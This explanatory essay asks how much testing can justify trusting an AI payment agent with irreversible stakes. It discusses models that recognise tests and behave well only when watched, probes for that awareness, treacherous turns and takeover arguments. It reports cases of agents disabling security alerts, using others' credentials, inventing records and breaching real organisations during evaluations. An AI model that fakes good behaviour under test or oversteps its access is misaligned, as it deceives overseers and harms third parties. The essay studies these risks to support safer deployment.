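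Suppose the company has established that the agent never pays an unapproved invoice in a test, and expects exactly one such invoice over the weekend. To be sure that the chance of the agent paying it is at most 5%, the company would need *q* to be at most 52.5%. The tests would have to be almost perfect copies of the weekend. Anything the agent reads could be a clue, so leaving out a letter as threatening as Saturday's would be enough to make a test inadequate.

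This is a worst case, and most agents that could tell the difference may not act on it. But the company can't easily measure *q*, because an agent that guesses badly when asked may still have information that it didn't use in its answer. OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and that even a continuation of a real conversation can be recognizable as a test when the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

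The payment company has an advantage over a general tester because it needs to imitate only its own office. It could rerun last month's invoices, including the disputed ones, on a copy of the system and compare the agent's payments with what its staff decided. That would expose an agent that never checks long-standing suppliers. It would be weaker evidence about an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because the company couldn't be sure the agent hadn't suspected one.

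An AI can still recognize a test when real money is at risk. An agent in a $500 trial might correctly suspect that the company had planted the unapproved invoice, even though the bank would really pay it. A dispute that arose in normal business would make a better test than one the company invented.

### Looking for awareness inside the model

Internal measurements could reveal awareness that a model never writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained probes on the activations of six models, and the probes distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model's activations can differ between an exam question and a customer's complaint without the model recognizing that it is being tested.

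To check a detector of test recognition, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's activations whether the symbol would appear, using three families of methods, including ten probes. None predicted it reliably, though the researchers considered this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

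The result comes from one specially trained model. The researchers built their detectors on the model's original version, so detectors made for the trained version might do better. But a developer that finds no internal sign of awareness can't yet conclude that the model was unaware.

Researchers can also intervene instead of just measuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who had trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. If this worked on ordinary models, a developer could compare an agent's behaviour with and without the adjustment, and a large difference would be a warning that the agent acts differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues knew how their model behaved with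 real users because they had trained it to behave that way. The payment company doesn't know how its agent behaves in real use, and it can't adjust the activations if it rents the model.

### Watching ordinary use

The most direct remedy is to observe an agent while it does real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model designed for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

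Ordinary use includes situations that no tester would think of. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover security notifications as well and disabled the alerts. A payment company might never think to test whether "don't bother the accounts office this weekend" would stop its agent from reporting a suspicious invoice.

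Models also seem to think about oversight much less in ordinary use than in tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are far below the 4.6% to 23.5% that Hsu and Arnesen found in real use. But the studies covered different models and counted different things, and Hsu and Arnesen looked only at situations resembling their test, which may be the ones that most often arouse suspicion.

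Some models evidently sometimes mistake real work for a test, so their good conduct in ordinary use may also depend on believing they are being tested. An agent may likewise behave well because it thinks someone is monitoring it, so a clean record on weekdays may be weak evidence of how it will behave over an unattended weekend.

Observation is also slow to reveal rare failures, because an agent that seldom fails can build up a long clean record. Monitors can miss a failure, and a safeguard that blocks a payment can prevent the company from seeing what the agent would have done next.

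The company could use other businesses' experience with the same model before it grants access, but those businesses had to rely on the model first. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures are too serious to risk seeing in real use. For these it returns to artificial situations, giving other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for conditions that make a model misbehave. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. When a search finds nothing, the developer again has to ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

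## When one broken promise cannot be undone

If the payment agent breaks its promise, the company loses $38,000 and can deny the agent access the following weekend. Suppose instead that the company handles payments for several banks, and the same access would let the agent send away $2 billion of their money. The company would not survive, so it could never use what it had learned about the agent. This is an *irreversible failure*, a broken promise that causes damage nobody can repair and leaves no second attempt.

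The gain is still $2,000, so the break-even probability rises from 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to about 99.9999% (a million to 1). Even that is only a minimum if the loss would bankrupt the company.

### Seventeen trials or three million

In the earlier example, each trial independently exposed half of the remaining unfaithful agents, so each kept promise doubled the odds that the agent was faithful. If that assumption holds, the company can become extremely confident after a small number of trials. Starting odds of 9 to 1 (90%) would rise to about 590,000 to 1 after 16 kept promises and almost 1.2 million to 1 after 17. The company could run these trials on weekday evenings in under a month.

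But the company has no evidence that unfaithful agents fail half of the time. It might instead suppose that its agent breaks the promise at some unknown rate, the same in every trial, and try to show that this rate is below one in a million. An agent that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

For a failure rate of one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about 3 million trials. If the agent passes that many, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below one in a million.

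Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. When nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 5%. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial records no side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a side effect, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to also ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm. The company should ask the same about an agent that could schedule a payment for next month.

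The confidence level means only that an agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would still pass all 3 million trials 5% of the time. To get a probability of failure for the coming weekend, the company has to start from some belief about the failure rate. If it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, it needs about a million failure-free trials to bring that probability down to one in a million. At $100 of staff time each, those trials would cost $100 million, as much as the agent would earn in 50,000 weekends.

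The gap between 17 trials and a million or more comes entirely from what the company assumes beforehand. If the company does not assume that unfaithful agents fail half the time, 17 kept promises show only that the failure rate is below about 16%, with 95% confidence.

### A ceiling on confidence

Suppose the company's assumption is nearly right, but 1% of unfaithful agents never err in small trials. Of 100,000 agents, 90,000 are faithful and 10,000 are unfaithful, including 100 that always pass. However many trials the company runs, those 100 will pass along with the 90,000 faithful agents. The company's confidence that an agent that passes is faithful therefore can't exceed 90,000/90,100, or about 99.89%.

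| Trials passed | Odds if every unfaithful agent fails half of the time | Odds if 1% of them never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 288 to 1 | 220 to 1 |
| 10 | 9,216 to 1 | 821 to 1 |
| 17 | 1.18 million to 1 | 899 to 1 |
| 100 | Astronomical | 900 to 1 |

At odds of 900 to 1, granting access loses about $2.2 million on average. When the possible loss was $38,000, the company could have tolerated 47 unfaithful agents in every 100 such agents. With $2 billion at risk, it can tolerate only about one in 111,000, and the trials can't show whether the true share is that low.

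Some of these agents might be waiting for a larger prize, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or might recognise the trials as tests. Others might have an ordinary fault. For example, if the register displays approvals differently for payments above $1 million, an agent that misreads that display would still pass every $500 trial.

### What safety engineers found

Aviation engineers faced the same problem with flight software. Regulators commonly asked for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. Even that limit allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

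Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and worked out how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once:

| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure |
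|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults as testers find them doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

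They also calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system. After the system has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run at least as long again. By the same formula, the company would need about a million clean weekends, or 19,000 years, to be 99.9999% confident that the next one would be clean. Anyone who claims such confidence after a short test must have had nearly as much before the test.

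Systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 16 days. The payment agent is closer to this case than to flight software, because it handles only one weekend a week and the company could run thousands of copies through simulated weekends.

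In a 2011 article looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation and the program that marks the results can be trusted. With an AI agent, the company also has to worry that the agent will recognise the simulation. Even if the company could run three million simulated weekends without a failure, they might be weak evidence about a real one.

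Newer methods for AI systems have the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for limiting the chance that a released system fails in a way its testers have never seen. But the procedure assumes a fixed distribution of situations the system will face. Trials with $500 at stake don't show how the system behaves on a weekend with $2 billion at stake, so repeating them can't support a guarantee about that weekend.

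### Adding other safeguards to testing

Engineers can sometimes build a very reliable machine from less reliable parts. Suppose the company has three agents vote on every invoice, and each wrongly approves one disputed invoice in 2,000. If their errors are independent, two or more will wrongly approve the same invoice about once in 1.3 million cases. By the rule of three, the company could check the rate for a single agent with just 6,000 failure-free tests.

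The difficulty is that the agents may not fail independently. If one kind of letter fools two agents together once in 100,000 cases, the vote fails at more than ten times the acceptable rate, and 6,000 tests would probably not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers produced 27 versions of the same program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Copies of one language model would presumably do worse than separately written programs, because they have the same parameters.

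Littlewood and Strigini discuss other ways to support a claim of high reliability. Engineers can keep a design simple, change a trusted design only slightly, prove that it has certain properties, or separate the safety functions from everything else. They can also point to a developer's past successes, although these are weaker evidence than people tend to think. If a developer's last 20 products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 21/22, or about 95%. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one strong enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

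According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry therefore prohibited anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler likewise recommend designing a system from the start so that engineers can analyse its reliability. A language model is close to the opposite of such a design. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) think that the established principles still provide a usable foundation for AI, but that AI urgently needs new measurements and safeguards. They also warn that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, not how dependably it does it.

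### The first critical try

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers can safely experiment only on AIs that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.
2. If development continues, people will eventually depend on an AI that could.
3. That AI's situation will differ from every earlier experiment, not least because it will be able to see that it has the option.
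4. The developers' safety methods therefore have to work the first time anyone uses them under those conditions.
5. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct them.

He calls this having to succeed on the "first critical try". In a 2026 essay, he suggests calling it the irretrievability problem instead, because people kept taking the older phrase to mean that nothing can be learned beforehand.

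To illustrate the problem, the essay describes competent people who prepared carefully and still failed. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Another NASA probe, the Mars Observer, flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood the physics, had tested its equipment and had flown earlier probes, but had never flown this one.

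These cases were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often such projects fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as an example of a complex project that went right on the first attempt that mattered. He calls the problem facing AI developers "generalization without room for mistakes". They have to get safe behaviour in dangerous situations by training and testing an AI only in safe ones, and they can't learn from a catastrophic failure and try again.

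Carlsmith doesn't think this is necessarily hard. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, although the friend has never had one. An AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. But he lists five things that make the problem harder with advanced AI:

- Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI is behaving well, even in a safe test.
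- They may see that it is behaving badly and be unable to train it to do better.
- They may lack access to the situations they need, such as tasks that take months to complete.
- The AI may deliberately undermine their tests.
- They may not understand how it reaches its decisions.

The number of safe tests also shrinks as an AI becomes more capable. An AI with $500 of access can do $500 of damage, but one that can break through most computer security may be dangerous to run at all. Passing the first dangerous test doesn't end the problem, because a more capable AI may later pose new dangers. Still, Carlsmith thinks an early success would be meaningful evidence that the approach works.

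### Whether smaller failures teach enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to the much stronger one that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. Sam Marks objects that the phrase plays down trial and error on tries that aren't critical. He argues that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and fix the problem. Carlsmith also expects people to learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI that attempts to take over and fails.

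Yudkowsky replies that he never denied this. The Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, but those lessons weren't enough to save it. For him, the question is whether developers will learn enough from weaker AIs to make their methods work on one that can kill everyone.

Yudkowsky has illustrated his pessimism with invented numbers. In his example, two dozen things change when AIs become able to kill everyone. Developers notice early versions of 12 and foresee another 6, but the remaining 6 surprise them, and a third of their safeguards fail. He concludes that everyone dies. One critic answered that two thirds of the safeguards should be plenty, as long as they overlap.

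The disagreement partly depends on how many of the safeguards have to hold. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. If each one prevents a different fatal problem, all six have to hold, which has about a 9% chance of happening. If any one is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of success is about 99.86%. But the experiment with 27 programs is a reason to doubt that the safeguards would fail independently, and even 99.86% is well below what the payment company needs.

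The other disagreement is over which differences between testing and use matter. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research accepts that an AI's good behaviour without the means to seize power is a poor guide to what it will do once it has them. But he argues that a difference between testing and use isn't in itself a strong reason to expect failure. He thinks the ability to take over matters mainly if the AI is working against its developers, because it would then hide the problem until it could succeed. So he wants developers to establish first that it isn't. Carlsmith's plan is similar, since he thinks the remaining leap to dangerous situations is much easier once an AI can't fake good behaviour.

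A $500 trial can expose a careless habit before it costs the payment company $2 billion, and the company can then try a different instruction and test again. It gets no such warning from an agent that behaves well until the $2 billion is at stake.

The way developers respond to the failures they do see can also be dangerous. Suppose a developer trains a model until it stops failing a test. The training may have removed the cause of the failures, or it may have taught the model to fail only in situations the test doesn't cover. The measured failure rate falls in both cases, and a developer under pressure to release the model has an incentive to believe the cause is gone.

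### When a test does the damage

The only downside of a staged test is the effort it takes, provided the test is really cut off from the world. In 2026, several tests weren't. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were set up incorrectly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, also during a cybersecurity evaluation.

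In both cases, outsiders bore some of the damage from testing what the models would do. These failures were repairable, and the developers learned a lot from them. A more capable model in an equally poorly contained test might do damage that can't be fully repaired.

The payment company should include this risk in its calculations. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that its copy of the payment system is still connected to the banks. Before testing, there is a 10% chance that the agent is unfaithful, and an unfaithful agent would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 17 tests. If that misbehaviour transferred the full $2 billion, the tests would cost the company about $20,000 on average, ten times what the weekend is worth. The company should therefore run the tests on a machine with no credentials for the real system, and have someone other than the agent confirm that the machine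 has none.

### Limiting what the agent can lose

The company can avoid most of these difficulties by not giving the agent access to the $2 billion. If it gives the agent an account holding only $38,000, the break-even probability returns to 95%, and a few trials may again be enough. The agent can still pay a normal weekend's invoices, so the company gives up little or nothing.

If the money has to stay in the same account, the company could cap the agent's payments instead. After two kept promises, the company was 97.3% confident in the agent and stood to gain about $919 on average from a weekend capped at $38,000. Suppose the cap would fail to stop an unfaithful agent one time in 10,000, the limit in the British nuclear guidelines. That adds an average loss of about $5,400, which outweighs the gain. For access to be worth granting, the cap would have to fail less than one time in 59,000.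 Two independent caps, perhaps one run by the company and the other by the banks, would be more than enough if each failed one time in 10,000.

Carlsmith suggests a similar aim for AI in general, which is to ensure that no single system can ever take over the world if it tries. He expects it to be harder to keep several AIs from being able to do so together, because people will probably use some powerful AIs to keep others in check.

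Another option is to make the agent's actions reversible. The banks could hold every weekend payment until Monday, when the accounts office could cancel any that lacked approval. But an action can disable the means of reversing it, as the faulty update to Viking 1 did, so the hold is useful only if the agent has no way to release the money early. Some actions, such as sending out the banks' customer records, can't be reversed at all.

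### Waiting for better evidence

When an action can't be undone, there may be a reason to wait even if acting now looks worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that develops a wild valley can't restore it if it later learns the valley was more valuable untouched, but if it waits, it can still develop the valley next year. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of keeping that choice open, which economists call *quasi-option value*. Waiting can have this value even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

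Suppose a year of weekend access is worth $100,000 to the company, and the company is confident enough to put the chance of a $2 billion loss at one in 40,000. The expected loss is then $50,000, so granting access now is worth about $50,000. Now suppose an inspection next week would reveal whether the agent is unfaithful. If the company waits, it gives up about $2,000 for one weekend but avoids the loss, so waiting is worth about $98,000. Even if the inspection caught only half of unfaithful agents, waiting would be worth about $73,000.

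Waiting helps only if the company will learn something that could change its decision. If the new inspection would miss the same agents that the trials missed, the company loses $2,000 for nothing. The government in Arrow and Fisher's example can learn about its valley without developing it, but the company can get some evidence about an agent only by giving it work. The company might therefore spend the delay running small trials and improving its inspection, instead of leaving the agent switched off.

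### What refusal costs

If none of this gets the company to a million to one, it should refuse. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same choice for critical software whose reliability nobody could demonstrate. People could deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They preferred openly deciding what risk was acceptable to claiming more than the technical evidence could support.

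Refusal will usually be a mistake in hindsight. At the 99.89% ceiling, the company turns away 900 faithful agents for every unfaithful one. Refusing them all is still right, because the 900 would have earned it $1.8 million and the unfaithful one would have cost it $2 billion. Access would have to be worth more than about $2.2 million per agent each weekend before refusing became the wrong choice. A faithful agent can do nothing to avoid being refused, since it has already passed every trial on offer.

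The risk might be justified on some weekends. If a bank needed one of Sunday's payments to stay solvent, the company could cause an irreversible failure by doing nothing. It would have to compare the probability of disaster with and without the agent, and using the agent, with its 99.89% chance of success, might be safer. The company could also ask someone from the accounts office to come in on Sunday and make that payment by hand.
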